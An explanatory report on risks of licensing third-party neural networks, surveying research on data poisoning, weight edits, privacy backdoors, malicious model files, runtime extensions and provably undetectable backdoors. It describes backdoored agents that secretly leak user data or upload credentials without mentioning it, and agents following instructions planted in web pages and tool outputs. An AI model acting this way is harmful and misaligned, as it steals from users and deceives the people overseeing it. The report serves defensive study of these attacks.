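# Buying neural network models from third parties: integrity risks for the buyer, confidentiality risks for the vendor

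## What is being sold, and what do buyer and vendor each want to protect?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output, such as a diagnosis or a reply, through arithmetic on a large set of numbers learned from data. Many organisations that rely on neural networks license a finished model instead of training their own. They receive it as a file, as a sealed component on a device, or as a service they reach over a network. The *buyer* licenses a model for its own use, and the *vendor* trained or owns the model and licenses it out. The buyer needs to know that the model is sound and that nobody has altered it. The vendor needs to stop others from copying it. These aims conflict because many of the checks that would reassure a buyer require access that would also let the buyer copy the model.

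### Weights, training and fine-tuning

A neural network consists of simple units called neurons, arranged in layers. VanNostrand, Kyriazis and colleagues (2019), in *Confidential Deep Learning*, give the calculation that each neuron performs. It takes the outputs $a_1, \dots, a_n$ of the neurons that feed into it, multiplies each by a number called a weight, and adds one more number, the bias:

$$w_1a_1 + w_2a_2 + \dots + w_na_n + b$$

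Most networks then pass this sum through a simple non-linear function. In a network that classifies images, the first layer holds the pixel values and the last holds a likelihood for each possible label. The *architecture* is the number and types of layers and how they connect. The *weights* are the numbers learned in training, and the term usually includes the biases too. Connecting every neuron in one layer of 1,000 to every neuron in the next layer of 1,000 takes a million weights.

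Training is the search for good values. The developer needs a set of examples with known answers and a loss function, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are. As Chandrasekaran, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *SoK*, describe the usual method, the developer's software draws a random batch of examples, computes the loss $\mathcal{L}$, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

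$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w}$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of the step. After many repetitions, the developer tests the model on examples held back from training. *Fine-tuning* is the same procedure started from the weights of a trained model, usually with a smaller, more specialised dataset.

Training sets a network's weights, which are much harder to interpret than source code. A buyer can inspect every one of a million weights and still have little idea what the network will do with an unusual input. But anyone who has the weights and the architecture can run the model immediately, without understanding how it works or having the data and computing used to train it.

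### Why organisations license

Almost no one can afford to train the largest models. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research organisation Epoch AI updated in November 2026, reports that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, and training costs by a factor of 3.5 a year. A newcomer would also have to pay for experiments before the final training run. When Epoch AI compared three AI companies, including the Chinese firms MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs accounted for less than half of research computing at each.

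These figures are a poor guide to models small enough to run on a microcontroller, the kind of cheap processor found in sensors and medical devices. For these models, the scarce inputs are data and skill. *Michscan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2025) notes that developers often train them on large proprietary datasets and then compress them to fit the device. A clinic without many labelled recordings can't make up for the shortage by buying more computing power.

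Surveys show that buying is common, though they do not cleanly measure a switch away from in-house work. According to Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence in enterprises* (2024), 53% of EU enterprises that used AI in 2021 had bought ready-to-use commercial systems. The most detailed figures come from American hospitals. ONC, the US government's health-IT office, found that 71% of responding hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, meaning software that produces risk scores or classifications for patients. Of those users, 80% had models from the supplier of their electronic records system, 52% had models from other third parties, and 50% had built some themselves. The shares overlap, so for many hospitals licensed models sit beside home-made ones. (About half of the hospitals that received the survey answered it.)

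Licensing also changes who can check a model. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals that developed their own models were more likely to evaluate models locally. The researchers attribute this to the similar expertise needed to build and evaluate a model. If they are right, the organisations most dependent on a vendor are often the least equipped to examine the models it supplies. In the ONC survey, 82% of hospitals evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy. But an accuracy test will usually miss a *backdoor*, hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs chosen by whoever planted it, because the model performs normally on other inputs.

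### Three forms of delivery

How much of a model a buyer can examine depends mostly on how the vendor delivers it. A buyer with *white-box access* can read the model's weights and architecture, while a buyer with *black-box access* can only send inputs and see outputs.

A vendor that delivers readable weights gives the buyer white-box access, which means the buyer can inspect, test, fine-tune and run the model on its own machines without sending data to anyone. Alibaba made its Qwen3-Omni model available for anyone to download in 2025. Private deals can also give the buyer readable weights. *AI Economics in the East*, from the investor blog MBI Deep Dives, describes how engineers from the Chinese company Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) install the weights on the servers of a bank or government agency, tune the model to the customer's data and hand it over. Such installations account for 85% of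 Zhipu's revenue, according to China Innovation Watch's *Zhipu and MiniMax burn $10 for every $1 in revenue* (2026). Unless the vendor encrypts the files, whoever administers those servers can read and copy them. The vendor can still keep its training data and methods to itself, and the buyer cannot read them directly from the weights.

A sealed model runs on the buyer's premises, but the buyer cannot inspect it. Shirodkar (2025), who heads Google's on-premises cloud business, announced in April of that year that Google's proprietary Gemini models would become available on customers' own sites. Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API* describes a version in which the customer buys and maintains Google-certified hardware, while Google supplies and manages the software. The model runs inside confidential virtual machines, a form of *enclave*, which is a hardware-protected area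 that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The customer's staff can send prompts, receive answers and list the available models. They keep their data on site and physically possess the machine, but have only black-box access to the model. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the same platform also supports Google's open Gemma models, so a customer could have one Google model it can inspect and another it can't.

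A vendor that sells access to a model as a remote service keeps the model itself. Hwang, citing the South China Morning Post, writes that in 2026 Alibaba offered Qwen3.5-Omni and Qwen3.6-Plus only through its cloud platform and chatbot website, although it had released the earlier Omni model openly. A customer who moves from the earlier Omni model to the new one no longer has the weights of the model it uses and must send its data to an outside service. It also cannot directly check whether the vendor has replaced the model. The vendor can keep almost everything about the model secret except its answers, and a customer who collects enough of them may be able to train a working copy.

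The chip maker NVIDIA, which sells hardware for sealed deployment, describes most current arrangements as a compromise between "competing security interests". In its comparison, a cloud service protects the vendor's intellectual property, open weights protect the customer's data, and an encrypted model on the customer's machines protects both. This is a supplier's account of its own product, and "both" refers only to the vendor's model and the customer's data, which is less than a buyer might assume. NVIDIA also says that each party can verify that the model runs in an approved environment free from tampering, but a model that already had a backdoor when the vendor encrypted it would still run there.

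### A hospital and its vendor

Suppose a hospital licenses a diagnostic model for a bedside monitor. The model runs on a microcontroller inside the monitor, reads the patient's heart signal, and raises an alarm when the rhythm looks dangerous.

The hospital's concern is *integrity*: the property that a model is the one agreed on and contains no hidden or unauthorised behaviour. These are separate requirements. If a technician loads an outdated but harmless version, the monitor has no hidden behaviour, but it isn't running the agreed model. If someone at the vendor plants a backdoor before release, every monitor may run exactly the agreed file and still stay silent when a particular pattern appears in the signal. (Chandrasekaran and colleagues use "integrity" more broadly, for the correctness of a system's outputs. On that usage an honest mistake, such as training on too narrow a range of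 patients, is an integrity failure too. Under the narrower definition it is a defect of quality.)

The vendor wants *confidentiality*, meaning that the weights, architecture and other inner details of the model stay unknown to those not entitled to them. VanNostrand and colleagues count a model as proprietary when it has a custom architecture or when its developer trained it on proprietary data. The heart model could easily qualify on both grounds. The hospital is normally responsible for protecting patients' recordings. If it fine-tunes the model on its own records, it also has a reason to keep the new weights private, because neural networks can memorise training data and later leak it.

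The hospital asks to examine the model before it puts the monitor next to patients. To do this thoroughly, its engineers want the weights, so that they can compare the installed model with the approved one, search it for planted behaviour and perhaps retrain it to disrupt anything they missed. But the file containing the weights is the vendor's product. Anyone who can read it can copy it, and a model that fits on a microcontroller takes moments to copy. The licence may forbid copying, but the vendor can enforce it only after noticing that someone has made a copy. Even if the vendor trusts the hospital's management, it may worry that a contractor will copy the file.

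Instead of handing over the file, the vendor could offer grey-box access, which Paul and Zuzak describe as letting the user observe the values that enter the network's final layer but not the weights. Alternatively, the vendor can prepare test inputs whose outputs would change if someone altered the model. The hospital can run these tests with only black-box access. Paul and Zuzak see problems with this for both sides. The useful test inputs tend to lie close to the line where the model switches from one answer to another, so they may reveal details that the vendor wants to hide, and a cautious vendor may refuse to produce them. The hospital has to trust tests written by the company it is trying to check, and a dishonest vendor could design them to pass.

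The conflict is milder when the hospital only wants to confirm that it has the agreed model. A vendor can publish a checksum, a short code computed from a file that changes if the file does, without revealing its weights. Someone must still be able to read the file on the monitor to recompute the code. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and agencies from seven other countries caution that such methods verify data only against its source. They don't reveal a change made before publication. White-box access is hardest to replace when the hospital wants to search for hidden behaviour.

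### Who may attack, and whom it harms

Neither party has only the other to fear. The table sets out the possible attackers in the hospital's case and its variants.

| Attacker | Stage | What the attacker may do | Party harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious vendor | Training, updates, or operation of a remote service | Plant a backdoor, or serve a cheaper model than the one in the contract | Buyer |
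| Attacker who has compromised an honest vendor | Data collection, training or release | Poison the training data, alter the weights, or steal them | Buyer and vendor |
| Intermediary, such as a device maker, download site or cloud host | Between release and installation, or during hosting | Replace or alter the model, or keep a copy | Buyer if the model changes; vendor if a copy leaks |
| Outsider after delivery | Use | Tamper with the device, or extract the model from it | Buyer through tampering; vendor through copying |
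| Buyer | Inspection or use | Copy the weights, or train a rival model on the outputs | Vendor |
| Buyer's insider | Installation, maintenance or use | Sell a copy of the weights, or alter the installed model | Vendor through copying; buyer through tampering |

Harm to one side can also hurt the other. A tampered monitor harms the hospital's patients and also damages the vendor's reputation, and an employee who sells the weights may leave the hospital in breach of its licence. So the two sides share an interest in keeping outsiders away from the device.

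Protections in the research literature tend to cover only part of this table, though a high reported success rate can obscure this. Paul and Zuzak assume that the attacker reaches the device only after deployment, and their method needs a reference measurement taken from a clean model beforehand, so it offers no protection against a backdoor that was there from the start. VanNostrand and colleagues aim to protect the vendor from a user who controls the device's operating system, memory and storage. They exclude attacks on the hardware and attacks through *side channels* (physical or timing traces of a computation that reveal something about it), although a hospital engineer with the monitor on a workbench could try either.

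The same backdoor calls for different defences depending on whether the vendor is malicious or is an honest one that an attacker has compromised. A compromised vendor does not know about the backdoor and would want to. It can open its training records, rerun its tests and send a repaired model. A malicious vendor knows what the hospital will look for and may design the backdoor to evade those checks. It may also refuse a check on the plausible ground that it would expose intellectual property. An honest vendor might give the same reason, so the hospital can infer very little from a refusal alone.

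A vendor's reputation and goodwill protect the buyer mainly against malice. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends buying from trusted providers but adds that this does not remove all risk. It notes that a provider's weaknesses may come from its own supply chain or from a cyber incident. A vendor compromised in this way may sincerely vouch for a corrupted model and put a genuine digital signature on it. The hospital would then receive exactly the file the vendor meant to send, and every check against the vendor's records would pass.

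## How can a model be corrupted before the buyer receives it?

An attacker can corrupt a model through its training data, its weights, an earlier model it builds on, the file that holds it or the software that runs it. Each route requires the attacker to control something different, so a precaution against one may not protect against another. Integrity here mostly means that the model has no hidden behaviour.

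### Poisoned training data

*Poisoning* means corrupting a model through its training or fine-tuning data. The attacker adds examples that pair a *trigger*, some feature of the input, with a wrong answer. Through ordinary training, the model learns to give that answer when the trigger appears. This backdoor is stored in the weights, along with everything else the network has learned.

Research on such backdoors largely starts with *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). The paper describes a user who sends a network's design to an outside trainer and accepts the trained network if it scores well on images the trainer has never seen. The trainer controls the whole training process but can't add parts to the network, so any trigger detector has to fit inside the agreed architecture.

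The researchers first tested a small network that reads handwritten digits with 99.5% accuracy. To the training set they added copies of digits with a bright pixel in one corner and a false label, and they tried all 90 pairings of a digit with a false label. Error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, while more than 99.9% of the marked digits received the attacker's label. The network has only about 280,000 weights, few enough to fit on many microcontrollers once compressed.

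Gu and colleagues then trained a larger network on 8,612 images of American roads to recognise stop, speed-limit and warning signs. The trigger was a sticker the size of a Post-it note, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. They corrupted one network for each sticker, and each classified more than 90% of stop signs with its sticker as speed-limit signs. When they put a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Average accuracy on clean signs was 90.0% for an uncorrupted network and between 87.1% and 90.2% for the three corrupted ones, so a buyer who looked only at the average would probably accept any of them. A buyer who checked each class might have had questions about the network with the bomb trigger, because its accuracy on clean speed-limit signs was 76.3%, compared with 88.3% for the uncorrupted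 network.

In the digit experiments, the attack worked when poisoned images made up 10% of the training set. A malicious trainer can easily arrange that, but an outsider who adds material to someone else's data usually can't. Vendors of large language models, though, gather much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can publish, and an outsider needs to supply only a tiny share of the training text for an attack to work.

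Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). They generally gave larger models more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the clean ones, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. A successfully poisoned model wrote normally until it encountered the phrase, then produced gibberish. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The team also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an existing chat model, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the training data.

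Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, cautions that these were simple backdoors with low-stakes effects. The team also tested the gibberish backdoor on models that had just finished their first stage of training, whereas a commercial model usually goes through several more. In a separate experiment, a trigger made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. Further training on clean text slowly weakened that backdoor, and how quickly depended on how the researchers had mixed the poisoned text into the training data.

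A corrupted *agent*, a language model that acts through software tools such as a web browser or a customer database, can do more damage than a model that only produces text. Developers fine-tune agents on traces, which are records of what an agent saw and what it did next. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, added traces in which a harmless-looking trigger preceded a command that sent the user's information to an outside server. After training on 100 such traces mixed with about 4,000 clean ones from a simulated shop, the agent leaked data in 97.1% of tasks containing the trigger. It completed about as many tasks as an agent trained on clean data, so an operator watching its performance would not have noticed the problem.

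An attacker may not need access to the dataset. Developers increasingly collect training data by recording a strong model as it uses websites and tools, then train a cheaper model on the recordings. Boisvert and colleagues planted malicious instructions in a tool's output and in hidden parts of web pages. The strong model sometimes followed them, and the cheaper model then learned from its recorded actions. When the planted text appeared again, the trained agent leaked data in 100% of the tool tasks and about 92% of the web tasks. The training explains only some of these leaks, because the trigger is itself an instruction to misbehave. Before fine-tuning, the same text worked in 17% of the tool tasks and 41% of the web tasks.

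A malicious vendor can go further because it controls everything the model learns from. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned open models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on pairs of conversations about programming tasks. The conversations in each pair were identical, except that the poisoned one had a system date in 2026, which served as the trigger, and an extra command that uploaded the user's credentials. Both ended with the same reply from the assistant, so the model learned not to mention the upload without being explicitly trained to conceal it. The fine-tuned agents ran the command on at least 99.6% of triggered requests, nearly always alongside the legitimate one. No reply mentioned the upload at the standard setting, and fewer than 0.4% did under more random sampling. When the researchers showed the original model the same upload, over 90% of its replies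 mentioned it.

The date trigger is hard for a buyer to detect before the date arrives. An agent that behaved well in an acceptance test in December 2025 would have begun stealing credentials in January, without any special input. Benchmark scores would not have helped much, because the poisoned 8-billion-parameter models scored about the same as the original across 18 benchmarks, though the 4-billion-parameter versions lost around six points.

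The table compares how much poison the language-model experiments needed.

| Experiment | Planted behaviour | Too few | Enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, training from scratch, 600 million to 13 billion parameters | Gibberish after a phrase | 100 documents | 250 documents |
| Boisvert and colleagues, fine-tuning for tool use | Data leak | 40 traces | 100 traces |
| Boisvert and colleagues, fine-tuning for web browsing | Data leak | Fewer than 225 samples | 454 samples |
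| Pallakonda and colleagues, fine-tuning, 4 billion parameters | Hidden upload | Fewer than 750 conversations | About 1,000 conversations, in many runs |

A vendor can't dilute the poison by adding clean data, but the number of poisoned examples needed isn't always 250. It depends on the behaviour and the training set-up. Near the threshold, whether the attack works can also depend on chance. Pallakonda and colleagues repeated one run with four random seeds and got success rates from 23% to 99.7%. They also found that once poisoned conversations outnumbered clean ones, most of the models that learned the upload began doing it on ordinary requests too. This makes them much easier to catch, which limits how much poison is useful to an attacker.

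### Direct changes to the weights

An attacker who can edit the finished model can corrupt it without access to its training data. A rogue employee could alter the file before release, or a stranger could download a public model, change it and upload it again under a similar name.

Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to plant backdoors in 18 language models by changing their parameters. The models had between 124 million and 31 billion parameters. The clearest success was Phi-2, which has 2.8 billion. Changing about 0.0002% of its parameters, a few thousand numbers, made it print a short marker word when the trigger appeared in its input. The search for those changes took under six minutes. The model's most likely next word stayed the same on all eight ordinary prompts tested, though eight prompts are too few to show much about how it would behave in daily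 use.

In the main series of runs, the marker appeared in 8 of the 18 models, and larger changes or other triggers produced it in a few more. Some runs were incomplete and the settings varied, so the results can't be used to rank models by vulnerability. Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B also produced a longer target, a formatted request to a software tool, but Phi-2 never did. Tanveer did not show that any agent software would carry out such a request.

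Small edits can also be fragile. When Tanveer rounded Phi-2's weights to 8-bit precision, the exact marker disappeared. Developers routinely round weights to fit a model onto a small device, so compression might disable some edits by accident. However, an attacker who expected the rounding could design an edit to survive it. The experiments did not include such an attacker or any model small enough for a microcontroller.

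### Backdoors inherited from a base model

Many vendors fine-tune a model that someone else published, and a buyer may then fine-tune it again. An attacker who publishes a popular base model can therefore reach buyers through honest vendors, without tampering with the vendors' data or computers.

Gu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor survives retraining. They took a corrupted network for American traffic signs and retrained its last three layers on clean Swedish signs, leaving the earlier layers, which detect visual features, unchanged. The new network recognised 74.9% of clean Swedish signs, compared with 72.7% for a network retrained from an uncorrupted original. On signs with the sticker that triggers the backdoor, it recognised 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the uncorrupted one. The researchers then found the neurons that responded to the sticker and multiplied the weights feeding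 them by 20 before retraining. Accuracy fell to 45.1% on signs with the sticker and 68.3% on clean ones.

So the sticker detector remained after retraining, and it still caused mistakes in a task its makers had not trained it for. The experiment did not show that an attacker could choose which mistake the model would make. It also favoured the attacker, because retraining did not change the layers that contained the detector.

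In a harder test, Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned corrupted language-model agents on clean data. They used up to 5,000 examples for tool use and, for web browsing, the original traces with every poisoned sample removed. The trigger still caused leaks in more than 90% of tool tasks and all web tasks, even as the agents improved at their ordinary work. The original poison rates were very high, at 50% for tool use and 25% for web browsing, so clean fine-tuning might more easily remove a backdoor planted with less poisoned data.

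A second experiment from the same team suggests that further training on clean data may not remove a backdoor. Starting from an agent trained on 5% poisoned data, the team applied reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, on 200 clean tasks. Task success rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the leak rate barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%. The reward depended only on finishing the task, which the agent could do while still leaking the data. Clean examples never contain the trigger, so training on them does little to directly change how the model responds to it. The English-to-German backdoor did fade under clean training, so backdoors don't always persist, but a buyer can't rely on fine-tuning to remove them.

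### Base models that capture the buyer's data

A corrupted base model can also harm the buyer even if all its answers are correct. In *Privacy Backdoors*, Feng and Tramèr (2024) altered pretrained models so that fine-tuning would write some of the buyer's records into the weights, where the supplier could later read them.

The idea relies on how training updates a single neuron. Take a neuron with input $x$, weights $w$ and bias $b$, whose output is

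$$h = \max(0,\; w \cdot x + b)$$

The attacker sets $w$ and $b$ so that very few inputs produce an output above zero. Suppose one training record $\hat{x}$ does. If $g$ is the rate at which the loss changes with $h$, and $\eta$ is the step size, the update subtracts $\eta g \hat{x}$ from the weights and $\eta g$ from the bias. The attacker knows the original values, so dividing one change by the other gives back the record:

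$$\frac{w' - w}{b' - b} = \frac{-\eta g \hat{x}}{-\eta g} = \hat{x}$$

Later training updates would normally blur the record captured in the neuron's weights, so Feng and Tramèr designed the neuron to switch off after its first capture. This keeps the record in place for the rest of the training. The capture sometimes fails, for instance when two records activate the neuron at once and the attacker recovers a mixture of them.

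In a small image network with 64 traps, most of the recovered pictures were indistinguishable from the originals. The method also recovered dozens of fine-tuning examples from two larger models, ViT for images and BERT for text. The tests covered only buyers who update all of a model's weights to build a classifier, not those who save compute by training just a small set of added weights.

The attacker must see the fine-tuned weights to read the traps. A hospital that adapts a diagnostic model to its patients' records can keep the weights from the vendor by keeping the model to itself, but the vendor will see them if the hospital returns the model for maintenance. An attacker who can only send queries learns less. Feng and Tramèr could still tell with 100% accuracy whether a particular record had been in the training data, and they recovered whole records from simple models. For a clinic's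 patients, even the presence of their record in the data may be sensitive.

One paper titled *Privacy Backdoors* tested differential privacy, a training method that adds noise to limit what a model can reveal about any one record. With a corrupted base model, the leak came close to the theoretical maximum. Some developers choose loose privacy settings because they assume real attacks will fall far short of that maximum. This assumption fails if the base model is untrustworthy. A separate 2024 paper with the same main title recommends that original developers publish checksums, which would make it harder to pass off altered copies of public models but would not detect a backdoor planted by the original developer.

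### Code hidden in the model file

Just loading a model file can compromise the buyer's computer, even if the model never runs. Many Python programs save models in a format called pickle, which can store both the model's data and instructions for rebuilding it. The buyer's computer carries out these instructions when it loads the file, so an attacker can add instructions that steal passwords or install other software.

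Safer formats omit the instructions. A file in safetensors, a format developed by the model-sharing site Hugging Face, contains arrays of numbers and their names, types and shapes. A program can read the file without executing anything in it, so merely loading the weights no longer lets whoever made the file run code on the buyer's computer.

This protection ends at loading. A backdoor of the kind described above consists of ordinary numbers in the ordinary places, and a format that preserves the weights also preserves the backdoor. The *SilentCall* agent would upload credentials just as reliably from a safetensors file, because the theft happens later, when the model asks for a command and the buyer's own agent software runs it. Converting a suspect pickle file to safetensors strips out the code and keeps any planted behaviour. (The conversion also involves opening the pickle file, so it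 belongs on an isolated machine.)

### Altered software around untouched weights

Besides its weights, a language model usually comes with configuration files that hold its settings and a *wrapper*, code around the model that builds the prompt and processes the answer. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) showed in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* that someone who controls these can change what the user sees without changing the released model. Their wrapper altered the model's answer, for example by adding text at the start, only when a hidden marker in the code matched values in a configuration file. They tested it on fifteen deployments, including closed models available to them only as remote services.

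Splitting the condition between two files makes each look harmless alone. It also makes the attack harder, because someone must supply the wrapper with a secret key on the machine where it runs. Simpler versions worked without the split, but an inspector could spot them more easily. The same weakness could affect a much smaller product, such as the hospital's heart monitor, where a few lines of code turn the network's output into an alarm. Changing those lines could silence the alarm even though every weight remained correct.

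The runtime, which sits below the wrapper, is the software that carries out the model's arithmetic. Runtimes accept extensions from third parties so that models can run quickly on many kinds of chip. In *(A)iSpy*, Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) built a malicious extension for ONNX Runtime, a widely used runtime. The extension is disguised as a speed improvement and can read and change numbers while a model trains. Runtimes differ in how much access they give extensions, and ONNX Runtime's training mode gives an unusually large amount.

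An extension on the vendor's training machine lets an attacker poison a model with far fewer images. The attacker contributes an image with an invisible mark, which the extension detects, magnifying the image's effect on the weights. With this method, a single poisoned image gave an attack success rate above 97% on three standard image datasets. The backdoor stays in the finished model, so the buyer receives it even if the extension never leaves the vendor's premises. The extension could also leak the vendor's training settings by hiding them in the released weights, and an accomplice recovered them without error in 19 combinations of model and dataset. Rahaman and colleagues used the same kind of access on the buyer's machine to change a clean model's outputs while the model ran.

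### Incidents outside the laboratory

In all of these studies, the researchers built the corrupted models or software themselves, so their results show what an attacker with a given kind of access could achieve but not how often anyone tries.

The real incidents that these papers cite involve ordinary software. In 2022 attackers compromised a package that PyTorch, a leading framework for building neural networks, depended on. Arif and colleagues note that this let the attackers steal SSH keys, the credentials programmers use to log in to other machines. Rahaman and colleagues point to similar compromises of LiteLLM, a package for connecting programs to language models, and XZ Utils, a general compression tool. According to Tanveer, the XZ Utils attack took about two years of social engineering. Security companies have also found pickle files carrying malicious code on public model-sharing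 sites. In these cases the danger came from code that stole credentials or opened a way into a computer, not from what a network had learned.

A suspicious model file can result from a mistake rather than an attack. When Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, a public collection of 39 models, they found one whose contents did not match its published hash (a checksum). They suspected its author had updated the model and forgotten to update the hash. None of the 24 comments on the model's page mentioned the mismatch, and 22 entries in the collection listed no hash at all.

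Incident reports probably undercount backdoors in model weights. Malicious code has to do something on the victim's computer, such as contact an unfamiliar server, and security staff know how to look for that. A traffic-sign network with a backdoor only gives an occasional wrong answer, which its owner may well mistake for ordinary error.

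## Can a buyer find a backdoor by examining the model?

A buyer who can read a model's weights can find some backdoors, mostly those planted through training data. Backdoors that a vendor builds directly into the weights are harder to find. For certain kinds of network, researchers have proved that no practical test can tell a backdoored model from a clean one. Integrity here means that the model has no hidden behaviour, not that the file is the one agreed on.

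### Why accuracy tests miss backdoors

Suppose a model gives a wrong answer on one input in a million. If a buyer tests it on 10,000 inputs drawn at random, the probability of seeing no error is

$$(1 - 10^{-6})^{10{,}000} \approx e^{-0.01} \approx 0.99$$

so the test misses the fault about 99% of the time. For a 95% chance of seeing it even once, the buyer would need about three million inputs, and someone would have to know the right answer to each. Such a fault can still matter in use. A heart beats roughly 100,000 times a day, so a monitor that misread one beat in a million would make a mistake on each patient about every ten days.

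A backdoor is even harder to find by chance, because the attacker can choose a trigger that ordinary inputs never contain. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, planted triggers such as "Quartz ledger:" in small language models. In one of these models, the phrase is four tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 49,152, so a random string of the same length would match it about once in 6 × 10¹⁸ attempts. The buyer therefore needs a way to search for the trigger or recognise signs of it in the weights.

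### A backdoor locked with a digital signature

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a buyer can have no practical way to find a backdoor by examining the model. Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model with a backdoor, then charges applicants for instructions on how to change a few details, such as the last digits of the amount they request, so that the model approves them.

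The formal version has three algorithms. *Train* is the honest procedure, which turns data into a classifier $h$ that answers +1 or −1. *Backdoor* is the attacker's replacement for it, and produces a classifier $\tilde h$ together with a secret key. *Activate* takes any input $x$ and the key, and returns a nearby input $x'$ on which the answer flips:

$$\tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x)$$

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell the classifiers that *Backdoor* produces from those that *Train* produces. An efficient test is one whose running time doesn't become impractically long as the model grows. The backdoor is black-box undetectable if this holds for testers who can only query the model, and white-box undetectable if it also holds for testers who can inspect the model's architecture and weights.

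An attacker can achieve the black-box kind for any classifier by using digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the secret key. The attacker treats each input as a message $m$ followed by some spare digits $z$, and adds a component to the classifier that checks whether $z$ is a valid signature of $m$. On ordinary inputs it isn't, so the classifier gives its original answer. To activate the backdoor, the attacker replaces $z$ with a valid signature of $m$, and the component flips the answer. In the bank's case, $m$ could be the applicant's name and income, and $z$ the low-order digits of the other fields.

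Finding an input on which the two classifiers differ would amount to forging a signature, even for a buyer who can read the weights and see the public key. Collecting examples of activated inputs doesn't help, because each signature works only for its own message. However, a buyer with white-box access might notice that the network contains a signature checker, which an ordinary classifier doesn't need. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the checker, though they show that some checkers fit into a network only four layers deep. A bank with a sealed or remote model can't inspect the network for a checker, and if digital signatures are secure, no set of test inputs can rule out such a backdoor.

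### A backdoor in the random numbers

The same paper gives a white-box result for a narrower class of models. A network built on random Fourier features has one hidden layer with random incoming weights, and training sets only the weights that lead to the output. The attacker draws the random weights from a slightly different distribution with a hidden periodic pattern. Adding the key to an input then flips the sign of every feature, which flips the answer. An efficient test for the pattern would also solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers.

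The attacker runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random number generator. A buyer could get cryptographic proof that training ran correctly and still receive a backdoored model, unless the proof also covered where the random numbers came from.

Anyone who sees one input before and after this backdoor is activated can subtract the two and obtain the key. A more basic problem is that the key gives its holder no advantage, an observation that Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. An outsider without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples, meaning small changes to an input that change the answer. The proof of undetectability still holds, so honest models of this type must be open to the same attack. Otherwise, trying the attack would distinguish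 them from backdoored models. A bank would therefore have reason to avoid the design even if it trusted the vendor.

### A proof for deeper networks

Bogdanov and colleagues set out to give the key's holder a real advantage, in networks with many layers. Their proof requires three things of the network:

1. The first layer multiplies the $n$ input values by a table of random numbers, drawn from a normal distribution, to give a smaller number $m$ of values. Training never changes this table.
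2. The remaining layers neither greatly magnify nor greatly shrink the difference between two inputs.
3. The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as the brightness values of pixels.

The attacker picks a random list $z$ of +1s and −1s, then draws the first-layer table $A$ so that $Az$ is almost zero. For any input $x$,

$$A(x + z) = Ax + Az \approx Ax$$

The later layers receive almost the same values for $x + z$ as for $x$, so the outputs are almost the same too. The holder of $z$ cannot choose what the model answers. What the holder can do is produce, for any input, a different one that the model treats as nearly identical, which might help someone create a false match or slip past a filter. (A vendor could also use the secret $z$ to prove that it trained the model.)

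The proof limits how well any test can detect the backdoor, even with unlimited computing power. The statistical distance between honest and backdoored models is of the order of $\sqrt{m/n}$. If half the models a buyer sees have the backdoor, the best possible test is correct with probability 1/2 plus half that distance. The strength of the backdoor is the distance between the outputs for the best pair of inputs that anyone else can feasibly find, divided by the distance for the holder's pairs. This ratio grows as $2^{n/m}$ divided by $\sqrt{nm}$ and by a factor for the distortion in later layers.

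Both quantities depend on how strongly the first layer compresses its input. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the formulas give:

| Compression $n/m$ | Distance $\sqrt{m/n}$ | Best possible guess at even odds | $2^{n/m}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.22 | 61% correct | About a million |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 50.5% correct | About 10³⁰¹⁰ |

With 20-fold compression, a 61% guess is weak evidence about one model, but a vendor who corrupted dozens of models this way would leave a trail that buyers could pool. The necessary test is simple. It adds up the squares of all the first-layer weights. Forcing $Az$ towards zero removes the part of each row that lies along $z$, which lowers the expected total by about $m$. Chance variation in the total has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2mn}$, so the shift is

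$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{2mn}} = \sqrt{\frac{m}{2n}}$$

standard deviations, or 0.16 at 20-fold compression and 0.007 at 10,000-fold. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that no other test can do much better.

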